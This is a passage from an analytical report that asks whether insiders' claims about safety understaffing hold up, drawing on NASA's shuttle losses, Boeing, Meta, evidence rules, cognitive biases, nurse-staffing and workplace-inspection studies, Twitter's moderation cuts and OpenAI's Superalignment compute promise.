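According to Warwick, Gehman said the accident had a physical cause, the foam damage, and an organisational cause, "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances". The Board's longer formal statement of the organisational causes begins with the shuttle programme's history and culture, and includes "years of resource constraints" and schedule pressure.

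The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed management much more confidently than it blamed budgets. In its synopsis, it called the accident "likely related in some degree to NASA's budgets, history, and program culture". In the next sentence, it called management practices "as much a cause of the accident as the foam".

The Board made a stronger claim in its chapter comparing the accidents, where it wrote that leaders' earlier policy decisions had weakened the safety structure and "contributed to both accidents". This is also stronger than the Rogers Commission's "might have been avoided". But those decisions covered budgets, contracts and lines of authority as well as staff numbers, and the Board never estimated the effect of staff numbers alone.

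One reason may be that the investigators were looking for things to fix. In an interview with Hofacker (2023, *Lessons from Columbia*), one of them defined a root cause as "the thing that you have to change so it doesn't happen again". That definition is sensible for choosing recommendations, but it doesn't require anyone to work out how much each cause mattered.

### Would more safety staff have saved Columbia?

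No safety representative took part in the 1986 call about Challenger's O-rings. In 2003, safety representatives attended the meetings of all three groups that dealt with the foam strike on Columbia, including the damage assessment team and the managers in charge of the flight, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that they "listened and concurred". The Board concluded that the safety organisation was ineffective because it lacked "capability and resources independent of the Shuttle Program".

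This is good evidence that having safety staff present was not enough. It is weaker evidence about whether more staff would have helped, because a representative with several jobs and no analysts may have had little to contribute. A better-staffed office could have done its own calculations and used them to argue its case. But many engineers had already noticed the danger, and several wanted pictures but lacked the power to get them. More safety staff with no more power would probably have failed too.

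The loss of experienced engineers may have mattered more. NASA relied on Boeing to estimate the damage with a computer model called Crater. Boeing had recently moved this work from California to Houston, and few of its experienced engineers had been willing to relocate. In October 2002 the shuttle programme had predicted that the move would increase risk. Columbia's last flight was the first for which the Houston engineers did the analysis without guidance from California. They used Crater for a piece of foam 400 times larger than the objects it was designed to model, and the result reassured managers.

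The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that the California engineers "might have cautioned" against this, and considered the episode typical of the turmoil that workforce cuts and reorganisation had caused. A headcount would not have revealed the gap, as was also true of Boeing's door-plug team in Renton. Houston could still have consulted the experts by telephone, but nobody there did, so inexperience was only part of the problem.

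The Board also compared NASA with organisations that had stronger safety checks. Before US Air Force launches, the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, independently verifies that the rocket is ready. The Board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches checked this way and 14.6% for commercial launches. The two groups may have used different rockets and had different budgets, so the checks may not explain all of the difference. Even if they do, the comparison can't separate the effect of more staff from the effect of independence, because the Aerospace Corporation had about 2,200 technical staff and was also free of schedule and cost pressures.

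## Do staffing claims hold up better than causal claims, and why?

In the Meta, Boeing and NASA cases, staffing claims have held up better than claims that a staff shortage caused harm, and claims that objections were overruled have held up best. In the table, "confirmed" means that documents, an official inquiry or a court supported the claim, and "open" means that nobody has settled it.

| Organisation | Claim | Kind | Status |
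|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | The company refused requests for 24 and then 45 more staff | Overruled objection | Confirmed |
| Meta | Facebook closed its Civic Integrity team | Staffing fact | Partly confirmed: the company says it moved the work elsewhere |
| Meta | Child-safety work had too few people | Adequacy judgement | Partly confirmed: a top executive agreed, but nobody set a standard |
| Meta | Too few safety staff harmed teenagers | Causal claim | Open |
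| Boeing | The company cut 900 inspectors | Staffing fact | Probably refuted |
| Boeing | Managers removed inspections despite inspectors' objections | Overruled objection | Confirmed |
| Boeing | Conditions at Renton contributed to the 737 MAX crashes | Causal claim | Open |
| Boeing | Too few inspectors led to the door-plug accident | Causal claim | Probably refuted |
| Boeing | The loss of experienced workers contributed to the door-plug accident | Causal claim | Partly confirmed |
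| NASA | Managers overruled engineers who opposed Challenger's launch | Overruled objection | Confirmed |
| NASA | The agency cut its safety staff before Challenger | Staffing fact | Confirmed, but without a full count |
| NASA | The shuttle workforce shrank by about 40% before Columbia | Staffing fact | Confirmed |
| NASA | Managers turned down a request for pictures of Columbia's wing | Overruled objection | Confirmed |
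| NASA | Cuts to safety staff contributed to both shuttle losses | Causal claim | Partly confirmed: the inquiries did not separate staff numbers from independence |
| NASA | Postponed safety upgrades would lead to a disaster | Forecast claim | Partly confirmed: a disaster followed, but by another route |

The most repeated staffing number, Boeing's 900 inspectors, is probably wrong, so the common view that insiders get the facts right but cannot prove the blame is too simple.

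Some causal claims have also succeeded, but mostly when they blamed something other than a shortage of safety staff. The Los Angeles jury found that Meta's negligence was a substantial factor in harming Kaley, whose lawyers had focused on the design of the apps. Accident investigators blamed the door-plug accident on Boeing's training, guidance and oversight. No claim that blamed the number of safety staff has been fully confirmed at any of the three organisations.

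### What an insider can see

Suppose a manager asks for ten more testers, the company refuses, and a faulty product later injures a customer. The manager has the email refusing the request, and the payroll shows that the company never filled the posts. A court or a legislature can demand both records. The Senate Judiciary Committee obtained Meta's emails in much this way. But nobody saw what would have happened if the company had hired the testers, so no record of it exists.

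American courts treat these two kinds of knowledge differently. Under Rule 602 of the Federal Rules of Evidence (2024 printing), witnesses may testify about something only if there is enough evidence that they have "personal knowledge" of it. This requirement is easy to satisfy because their own testimony can supply the evidence. A committee note on the rule adds that a witness testifying about something that can be seen or heard must have been in a position to notice it.

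Ordinary witnesses may also give opinions, but Rule 701 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2011) allows only those that are based on what the witness perceived, help the court, and need no scientific, technical or other specialised knowledge.

Expert opinions have to meet a stricter test. Under the current Rule 702, in effect since December 2023 (Counsel Stack, *Federal Rules of Evidence*), the side that calls an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case.

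Ed Pierson, for example, could testify that the head of the 737 programme refused to stop the production line at Boeing's Renton factory, because Pierson was in the room. He could probably also say that a crew looked exhausted. But his suggestion that tired workers might have produced a faulty sensor would need an expert who could trace the fault.

The rules depend on the basis for each statement, so one person can be both kinds of witness. Rule 702 accepts expertise that comes from experience, and Roger Boisjoly might well have qualified as an expert on booster seals. He was right about the danger from cold, but he would still have had trouble meeting the requirement for sufficient data because he had none to quantify it. A court deciding who should pay for an injury has good reason to exclude a poorly supported opinion, but managers deciding whether to launch a shuttle should give the same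 opinion much more weight, because waiting for better data only delays the launch.

Imwinkelried (2025), in *The Continuing Battle Over the Epistemology of Lay and Expert Testimony*, notes that lawyers try to persuade courts that their evidence is lay testimony because expert testimony faces "much greater hurdles". Insiders can also present a causal inference as an observation without meaning to. "The shortage was hurting people" sounds like something the speaker saw, even if they saw only the shortage. Newspapers and congressional committees don't have to apply Rule 702, so Frances Haugen could tell senators that Facebook's neglect of local languages was causing violence in Ethiopia without first showing how she knew.

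The difference between staffing and causal claims therefore comes mainly from access to evidence. Investigators can refute a false staffing claim within days if the company shares its records, while a true causal claim may stay open forever. So "open" in the table does not mean "probably false".

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

An accident changes how people judge what led to it, but not the payroll records from before it. People who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was, which is called hindsight bias. They also judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew, which is called outcome bias.

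*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments on hindsight. Students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated how likely each of four endings had been. According to GreaterWrong's *Hindsight bias*, a discussion forum page, there were five groups: four each heard that a different ending had happened, and the fifth heard nothing about the ending.

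The students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory an average chance of 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. The students who were not told the outcome gave a Gurkha victory 21%, while those told that the Gurkhas had won gave it 38%. At least three of the four groups that were told an outcome had been told a false one, but each group rated its outcome as more likely than the uninformed students did.

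In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the ending to answer as if they didn't. They still gave that ending too high a probability. Trying to ignore the ending doesn't remove the bias, which matters in safety cases because investigators and journalists often try to imagine what a manager should have foreseen.

The exact numbers deserve some caution. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replication studies, lists three attempts to replicate Fischhoff's paper. One succeeded, repeating the second experiment with 890 people, and the other two failed.

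Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). They asked 20 students to judge medical decisions on a seven-point scale from inexcusable to clearly correct. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but had an 8% death rate. The students rated the decision more highly when the man survived than when he died, although the odds were the same both times.

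Both biases favour an insider who blames a shortage after a disaster. The shortage looks like an obvious danger, and the refusal to fix it looks worse than it would have the day before. But what juries have since decided about Instagram doesn't make Meta's August 2021 refusal to fund the 45 staff positions Nick Clegg wanted a better or worse decision. The biases can also protect a company that got lucky, because a reckless staffing cut looks sensible as long as nobody gets hurt.

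A dated warning such as Boisjoly's memo avoids hindsight bias, but it can't show whether the extra engineers he wanted would have prevented the launch.

### How staffing claims go wrong

An accurate staffing number can still mislead, usually because it measures something other than what the reader assumes.

- People report a plan as a cut, as with Boeing's 900 inspectors. Two payroll totals, from before and after, would have exposed the mistake.
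- People count a reorganisation as a closure, as may have happened with Facebook's Civic Integrity team. Companies can make the reverse error by pointing out that everybody still has a job, when some of them no longer work on safety.
- Someone chooses a convenient start date. Boeing's choice of 2019 is one possible example. If a team had 100 members in 2019, 60 in 2021 and 90 in 2024, a critic could say it had shrunk by 10% and the company could say it had grown by 50%.
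- The number has no denominator, like Meta's 40,000 safety and security workers. An insider who says "only five of us" also leaves out how much work there was.
- The count leaves out contractors. The number of civil servants working on the shuttle at NASA headquarters fell by 90% between 1993 and 2002, while the whole shuttle workforce, including contractors, fell by 42%. Anyone who quoted only the headquarters figure would make the cuts look more than twice as deep.

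Either side can make most of these errors. They are also fairly easy to fix by counting again, whereas there is no comparable fix for a causal claim that was wrong about what would have happened otherwise.

### Famous cases are a biased sample

The table can't show how often insiders are right in general, because a case is more likely to become famous if someone confirms part of it. Suppose 1,000 insiders say that their employers starved safety work, and 500 of them are right. If journalists find convincing documents for 40% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones, they will publish 200 true stories and 25 false ones. Readers would see insiders who were right 89% of the time, when the real figure was 50%. (All these numbers are invented.)

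This selection probably favours staffing facts over causal claims. A careful journalist can check a headcount before publishing it, but has no similar way to check whether more staff would have prevented an injury. A published story will therefore often blame an injury on understaffing when only the headcount has been checked. The gap in reliability between the two kinds of claim is probably smaller across all insider allegations than in the famous cases.

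Settlements may also widen the apparent gap. A company has the most reason to settle the cases it expects to lose, so some of the strongest causal claims never reach a verdict. The claims that Meta settled may be among them.

Accidents also attract attention that helps confirm earlier complaints. *FAA has doubled the cases it has opened against Boeing* (Koenig, 2024) reports that in August 2024 the FAA had 16 pending enforcement cases against Boeing, half of which it had opened since the door-plug accident in January. An FAA manager said inspections had increased after the accident. An insider at an equally careless factory that happened to avoid an accident would have had less chance of being proved right.

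### What the substantiation rates measure

Large sets of complaints include reports that no newspaper covered, so they avoid the bias of looking only at famous cases. The largest is in NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX runs reporting systems for employers. At the median organisation, investigators substantiated 44% of the allegations they decided, down from 46% the year before.

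Across all organisations, investigators substantiated 69% of reports about product quality and safety, 64% of those about health and safety, and 16% of those about retaliation. They substantiated 50% of reports from people who gave their names and 34% of anonymous ones, perhaps because they could go back to a named person for details.

These figures are encouraging for people who report safety problems, but NAVEX's way of counting raises them. It counts a report as substantiated even if it was only partly correct, and leaves out reports that investigators closed for lack of information. If investigators closed 30 of every 100 reports for that reason, a 44% rate would mean they had upheld only about 31 of the 100. The employers also investigated themselves, and none of NAVEX's 24 categories is about understaffing.

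The government finds violations in a much lower share of aviation complaints. Malone's *Seattle Times* analysis, *Most complaints against Boeing, FAA go nowhere, frustrating whistleblowers*, examined 728 aircraft safety complaints that the FAA had received since 2020. The agency found violations in 8.5% of them, or about 62. It had dismissed nearly four in ten before gathering facts, so the rate among complaints it investigated was about 14%. According to AVweb's *Report Finds FAA Ignores Majority Of Whistleblower Complaints*, the FAA disputed parts of the analysis and said it investigated more complaints than the newspaper had claimed.

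A low rate of violations does not mean that the other complaints were false. Malone explains that the FAA may dismiss a complaint because it repeats an allegation already under investigation, and that allegation may turn out to be true. A factory can also be badly short of people without breaking a rule, so an accurate report of a shortage would count among the complaints that led to no finding of a violation.

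Retaliation complaints are upheld even less often, but in these cases OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, decides whether an aviation employer punished a worker for raising a concern, not whether the concern was correct. Of the 66 outcomes it recorded in the 2023 fiscal year, two were findings of merit, 43 were dismissals, nine were settlements and 12 were withdrawals. A worker whose safety warning was right could lose such a case if the employer had fired them for something else, and a worker whose warning was mistaken could win.

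Depending on the source, someone could say that insiders are right 69% or 3% of the time. Most of that difference comes from what each body asked and what it counted as a success. None of these bodies separates staffing facts from causal claims, so we can't use their figures to judge whether one holds up better.

A report's overall conclusion can hide problems that its investigators confirmed. In one recent case, an FAA medical officer complained that a shortage of medical officers was delaying reviews of pilots' medical certificates and endangering the public. FAA's *Report of Investigation* (2024) concluded that the allegations were "not substantiated". But the investigators confirmed some delays, and wrote that the office needed more medical officers and needed support staff even more.

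The FAA mainly rejected the causal claims. It said the biggest reason for the delays was that pilots took a long time to send information. It also saw no substantial danger to the public, because few certificates needed a medical officer's review and the rules forbid pilots to fly when they know they are medically unfit.

The FAA's argument that the workload was light contains a mistake. Of 802 certificates that reached the last stage before the medical officers, other staff resolved 25% to 50%, or 200 to 401. The FAA concluded that 200 to 401 were left for the medical officers, but the correct range is 401 to 602. The FAA also divided the cases among 30 medical officers to get about one a month each, which leaves out the rest of their work, such as deciding whether pilots with disqualifying conditions can fly safely.

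The Office of Special Counsel (2026), an independent agency that handles disclosures by federal employees, used the better estimate of 400 to 600. It told the President that it disagreed that the disclosure was unsubstantiated, and that the FAA's safety conclusions did not appear reasonable. By then the FAA had raised the number of medical officers from 52 to 78, a 50% increase that the Office's *Whistleblower Disclosure Highlights FAA Medical Certification Backlogs and Airspace Safety Concerns* (2026) reported as 40%.

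The hiring suggests the whistleblower was right about the shortage. It is much weaker evidence that the shortage had endangered anyone, since an agency might hire more doctors just to shorten the queue. The whistleblower had also warned that slow medical reviews could leave the country short of air traffic controllers. In 2023 the average review for controllers took 133 days, and candidates could not start training until it was finished. The Office of Special Counsel noted that the FAA never addressed whether these delays had prolonged its shortage of controllers.

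## Has the effect of safety staffing on harm ever been measured?

Researchers have measured the effect of safety staffing on harm, mostly in hospitals. Nurses do a great deal of safety work by watching for signs that a patient is getting worse and acting on them, and the number of nurses doing this work varies widely between hospitals. Researchers have also measured how workplace inspections affect injuries. The effects they find are usually modest, and some good studies found no effect on deaths.

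### Nurses and deaths after surgery

*Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2014) compared 300 hospitals using a survey of 26,516 nurses and the records of 422,730 patients aged 50 or over who had common operations. About 1.3% of the patients died in hospital within 30 days of admission. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with a 7% increase in the odds of death, or about nine extra deaths per 10,000 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in odds (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) was 3% to 11%.

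Hospitals with more nurses also differ in other ways, which can bias comparisons in either direction, as Cook, Gaynor and colleagues (2010) explain in *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes*. Well-staffed hospitals may also have better equipment and managers, which would make nurses look more useful than they are. But hospitals also put more nurses where patients are sickest, which would make nurses look less useful than they are.

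The European result depends heavily on the adjustments. When Aiken and colleagues adjusted only for differences between countries, staffing had almost no relation to deaths (0.5% higher odds per extra patient). The 7% figure appeared once they also adjusted for the patients' illnesses, the nurses' education and the type of hospital. We should expect this change if better-staffed hospitals treat sicker patients, so it doesn't suggest an error. But the result is reliable only if the adjustments are sound, and Aiken and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison made at one point in time provides little evidence about causes.

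### When a law or an accident changes the staffing

A better test needs staffing to change for reasons unrelated to the patients. In July 2016 the Australian state of Queensland set minimum staffing for general medical and surgical wards in 27 public hospitals. On average, the wards had to have at least one nurse for every four patients during the day and evening, and one for every seven at night.

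*Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 that the law did not cover, using records of nearly 490,000 patients from before the change and two years after it. The odds of dying within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals under the law (interval 5% to 16%). The odds rose by 7% in the other hospitals, although a rise of that size could easily be chance. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that the law's hospitals improved by about 17% relative to the others, with a range of 7% to 26%.

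Queensland did not choose the 27 hospitals at random, so something else may have improved there at the same time. The staffing data are also weak. *RN4CAST Australia*, a presentation by the researchers (Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, 2021), reports that only 32% of nurses answered the first survey and 27% the second, and that 36 of the 55 hospitals had reliable staffing figures.

The low response rate can't explain the fall in deaths, because the researchers took those figures from hospital and death records. They also found that one fewer patient per nurse went with 7% lower odds of death (interval 1% to 14%), close to the European figure. But at that rate, a 17% improvement would take about two and a half fewer patients per nurse. Unless staffing improved that much, something else contributed. The state health department, which had introduced the minimums, also helped pay for the study.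 The study is still good evidence that the extra nurses saved lives, though perhaps fewer than the comparison of hospitals suggests.

The evidence from California is less encouraging. The state passed a similar law in 1999 and began enforcing it in January 2004. Cook and colleagues studied 294 hospitals before and after. The 53 hospitals with the fewest nurses per patient went from 7.1 patients per nurse to 4.7, while the 51 with the most stayed at about 3.4. If more nurses prevent deaths, the first group should have improved more.

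Cook and colleagues measured "failure to rescue", the share of patients with a serious complication who then died. This fell less in the hospitals that had been short of nurses (from 17.7% to 15.5%) than in those that had not (from 16.0% to 12.7%). The full analysis also found no effect of staffing, but the estimate was imprecise, so a modest benefit remains possible.

Raja (2023), in *How do hospitals respond to input regulation?*, studied the same law over a longer period, to 2008. Hospitals that had been below the minimum gave each patient about 58 more minutes of nursing a day, partly by hiring younger nurses and nurses with a lower licence. Heart-attack patients went home 5% sooner and did not return more often, which suggests better care, but no fewer of them died in hospital. Raja notes that most such deaths happen in intensive care, where older rules had already fixed the staffing.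 That may be right, but it is an after-the-fact explanation, and it does not fit well with the deaths apparently avoided in Queensland.

A popular parental leave programme in Denmark unintentionally cut the number of nurses by 15% in hospitals and 10% in nursing homes, according to *The Returns to Nursing* (Friedrich and Hackmann, 2021). More heart-attack patients were readmitted to hospital within 30 days, but hospital deaths did not measurably rise. Nursing home deaths did rise, by 13% among residents aged 85 and over according to the working-paper version of the study.

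This is a strong design because the leave programme had nothing to do with how sick anyone was. Parents of young children left, so the mix of nurses may have changed as well as the number. That matters for estimating the value of one nurse, but much less for whether losing nurses can kill people. The contrast between the two settings may be the most useful result. The same shortage can do very different amounts of damage depending on what else can keep a mistake from causing a death. A hospital has doctors and an intensive care unit to catch what a nurse misses, and a nursing home has much less of this.

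Newer studies have not settled the matter. In *Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay*, Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues (2026) compared staffing on each of 82 Japanese wards with that ward's usual level, which controls for permanent differences between wards. They matched patients who received less nursing than was normal for their ward with similar patients who received at least the normal amount. Of the patients who received less, 3.1% died, compared with 2.8% of the others. If staffing made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 50.

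Before the matching, the gap was 3.3% against 2.5%, so differences between the patients explained more than half of it. Unrecorded illness could explain some of the rest. Morioka and colleagues found no link between deaths and staffing in the evening and at night. But the difference in staffing between the two groups was only about a third as large then as during the day, so this is weak evidence that night nurses matter less.

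A study can also find no effect because the policy it examined didn't add many nurses. *Effect of Nurses' Working Conditions Improvement Policy on Patient Outcomes* (Yoon and Kwon, 2026) found no significant change in deaths at 60 Korean hospitals that received money to improve nurses' working conditions, compared with 39 that did not. The hospitals could spend the money on wages or childcare instead of new staff, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of staffing.

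Low staffing on hospital wards probably causes deaths. But the effect of one patient more or less per nurse is small enough that a study of 300 hospitals can fail to detect it, and anyone who had seen only the California results could reasonably have concluded that there was no effect.

### Inspecting workplaces at random

None of these studies randomly assigned nurses, but regulators have randomly assigned safety inspections. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs than the others, and that the researchers had found no effect on employment or wages.

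Four hundred pairs is a small sample for something as irregular as injuries, so the same researchers' later study of a federal programme is a valuable check. It followed 13,251 unusually dangerous workplaces that had been in OSHA's inspection lottery between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years, which narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arnold Ventures, which supported the study, called the result "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence".

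The 3% estimate is probably too low for the effect of an actual inspection. About 20% of the workplaces chosen by the lottery were never inspected, and OSHA inspected 24% of the others within the next three years anyway, which narrowed the difference in inspections between the two groups. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel 2023) estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The researchers had committed to the 3% analysis in advance, so it is the better test of whether inspections work at all. The 9% estimate may be a better guide to how much they help, but it depends more on how the researchers handled the workplaces that did not follow the lottery.

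Either way, the benefit looks large for an inspection that cost OSHA about $3,400. The implications for a company's own safety staff are less clear. Government inspectors can impose penalties and don't depend on the firm for their jobs. NASA's safety staff lacked that independence, so random inspections could work well even if hiring more staff like NASA's would not.

### Twitter after the staff cuts

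Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, on 27 October 2022. Most of its employees soon left, including many who worked on trust and safety, the company's term for work such as removing abuse. Of recent events, this one seems most likely to show what happens when a platform loses its safety staff.

Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, sampled English-language posts from January 2022 to June 2023. They searched for slurs and used software to filter out posts that were not hostile. When they checked 100 of the remaining posts by hand, 91 were clearly harmful. The weekly number of hateful posts was 50% higher after Musk bought the platform, while the number of ordinary posts rose by only 8%. The difference was far too large to be chance, and the increase was still 44% when they left out the worst week.

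An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), covered a much shorter period and found that hate speech roughly doubled. Hickey and colleagues attribute most of the difference in results to one insult they removed from the word list and to the high level of hate speech in the weeks just before the purchase.

Hateful posts also received 70% more likes a week, contrary to Musk's statement that fewer people were seeing them. Likes on ordinary posts grew more slowly, though the size of the increase is unclear. The paper gives it as 4% in one place and 24% in another, and its weekly totals imply 32%.

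The increase is well established, but its cause is not. Hate speech began to rise shortly before Musk took over, while the safety staff were still there. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users may have expected looser rules, since Musk had promised them. The company then restored some accounts it had suspended for promoting hate, and in April 2023 it deleted protections for transgender people from its policy. A national election also took place in November 2022, and the following spring a beer advertisement with a transgender performer set off an angry boycott.

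Either the staff cuts or looser rules could explain why the increase lasted for months, long after the excitement over the purchase should have faded. Even a full team of moderators would have left many of these posts up under the looser rules. Hickey and colleagues call the smaller safety team a "tempting explanation" and say they can't evaluate it. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need a case in which the company cut moderators for some languages but not others and kept the same rules for all of them.

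### What Meta, Boeing and NASA lacked

The hospital and inspection studies could measure the effect because researchers had many similar units to compare, staffing or inspections that varied for reasons unrelated to risk, and a reliable count of the harm. Researchers also had a reliable count for Twitter, but it was a single company that made many changes at once, so they could not isolate the effect of staffing.

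Harm is hard to count reliably. Cook and colleagues also studied bedsores, which good nursing should prevent, and found that recorded rates had risen in the best-staffed hospitals. They suspected that attentive nurses were recording more of the sores, so they did not analyze them further. Deaths don't have this problem, because a hospital will notice a death however few nurses it has.

Boeing's factories do the same jobs on hundreds of aeroplanes, which is ideal for a comparison, but its defect counts have the same weakness as the bedsore records. Boeing also chose which inspections to remove, because it judged those manufacturing processes stable. If it chose well, the jobs that lost their inspections were the safest, and comparing them with the rest would make the removals look harmless even if they were not. Boeing could have avoided both problems by removing inspections from a random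 half of the eligible jobs and having inspectors recheck a sample from each half.

NASA had too few shuttle flights to measure whether cutting safety staff made accidents more likely. Suppose the cuts had doubled the chance of losing a shuttle from 1% to 2% per flight. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, NASA would have needed about 2,300 flights at each level of staffing. Columbia's last flight was the 113th of the shuttle program. NASA also had no comparison group, because it didn't cut staff for some shuttles and keep them for others. Counting near misses such as damaged O-rings would have provided more events to analyze, but the people responsible for tracking those problems were among the staff NASA had cut.

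Meta has more than enough users to measure the effect of safety staffing, but it had no comparison group. The 45 people Nick Clegg asked for would have worked on safety for the whole platform, so the refusal left every teenager on it without them. Nobody routinely counts depression among Instagram's users the way hospitals count deaths, which also makes the effect hard to measure.

A study of Meta could probably answer a narrower question, whether teenagers who report threats come to more harm when they wait longer for an answer. A teenager who reports a threat just after a rush of other reports may wait longer for reasons unrelated to how serious the threat is. Comparing such teenagers with those who reported at a quiet time would answer the question, provided that someone recorded what happened to them afterwards. Meta could do this study with its own records, and could do a better one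 by randomly choosing which of the less urgent reports to answer first.

Even a precise average would not establish what caused the harm in an individual case. If one more patient per nurse raises the odds of death by 7%, the formula applied earlier to the invented factory gives a 6% chance that the added workload caused a particular death. It would take more than ten extra patients per nurse to raise that chance above 50%. McHugh and colleagues estimated that Queensland's minimum staffing levels prevented 145 deaths, but no one can identify the people who were saved.

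## What have insiders said about safety resources at AI labs, and what has been confirmed?

OpenAI probably gave its Superalignment team far less computing power than it had publicly promised. This is the best-supported claim about safety resources at an AI lab, though it rests on people's accounts rather than published records. The insiders who drew the most attention in 2026 spoke mostly about priorities and danger and said little about staff, money or computing power.

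### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years on the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. (Compute is computing power, which for AI mostly means time on specialised chips called GPUs.) Leike said at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

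It made sense to promise computing power instead of a number of employees because the team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good as a person at alignment research, and run it at a very large scale. For that plan, having many chips would be more useful than having many people.

But the promise was vague about the total from which OpenAI would take the 20%. Read literally, the total was the computing power the company had already secured by July 2023. The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date", so its readers could easily have thought that OpenAI meant a fifth of everything it would acquire over the next four years. For a fast-growing company the difference is enormous. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing in the first year and doubled its capacity every year, which gives 1,500 units over four years. A fifth of everything would be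 300 units. A fifth of the original 100 units, supplied every year, would be 80 units, or about 5% of the total. (These numbers are invented.)

The schedule was unclear too. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate its share. The 20% promise might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, about ten months after the announcement. With the same invented 100 units, the team should by then have received about 17 units on the first reading, 4 on the second, and perhaps only 1 on the third.

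OpenAI also promised the computing power to research on a problem rather than to a particular team. It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams" to contribute, so computing power that other teams used for the same research would count. Computing power used to make ChatGPT safer probably would not count, because OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on current models.

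OpenAI did not explain why it chose 20%, so nobody could tell from the announcement whether even the full amount would have been enough.

### What the team received

When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for several months and had "sometimes" been short of computing power. He also wrote that the research was getting harder to do, which is a judgement about whether the team's resources were adequate. As the team's co-leader, he was well placed both to know about the shortages and to make that judgement. But he did not accuse OpenAI of breaking its promise in these remarks.

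Kahn reported that accusation four days later. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him it had never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also request extra "flex" computing between budgets, but the sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and the sources said Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

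Claims about refused requests were best supported at Meta, Boeing and NASA, largely because the requests were in writing. OpenAI's quarterly budgets and records of flex requests could confirm or refute similar claims about OpenAI just as easily, but Kahn cites no documents. McGrew, Murati and the company did not respond to him.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, had already replied to Leike publicly, thanking him and writing that OpenAI had to keep "elevating our safety work" as the stakes rose with each model. They also emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical work about future ones. That is a reason, possibly a good one, for spending less on Superalignment, but it is not a denial that the team was short of computing power.

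The whole team had about 25 members when it closed, so several of the six unnamed sources had probably worked together and talked about their grievances. This makes their accounts weaker evidence than six independent ones. But OpenAI's exit agreements allowed the company to take back shares from former employees who criticised it, and people taking that risk are less likely to invent a story. Altman said that he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing the agreements.

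The sources all described a shortage of computing power but disagreed about when it started, and therefore about its cause. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and Altman returned within days. Sutskever never went back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its computing power. Another source said the team had been short from the beginning. If the five are right, the team's share depended on having a powerful ally, which a fixed commitment should have made unnecessary.

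The refusals are hard to interpret without knowing how often OpenAI turned down other teams. If it turned down most flex requests from every team, the refusals show that chips were scarce, not that safety had the lowest priority. But scarcity would be a weak excuse for missing the 20%, since a share is reserved in advance to protect it when others want the chips.

It is also hard to tell how much research the shortage prevented. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. Kahn's source said the lack of computing power held back more ambitious ideas, but the article doesn't say what they were.

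Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on what the promise meant. If it meant 20% every year, and the sources are right, OpenAI missed by a wide margin. It could also have meant delivering most of the computing in the fourth year, though that reading seems strained. In that case, OpenAI technically has until July 2027 and could still deliver through other teams.

OpenAI probably abandoned its computing commitment, but the figures that would prove it are not public. If the company had planned to supply most of the computing in the fourth year, it would have had little reason to disband its main team in the first year.

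### What witnesses said in court

Elon Musk, who helped fund OpenAI at its founding, sued the company, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in 2026, and former insiders testified under oath.

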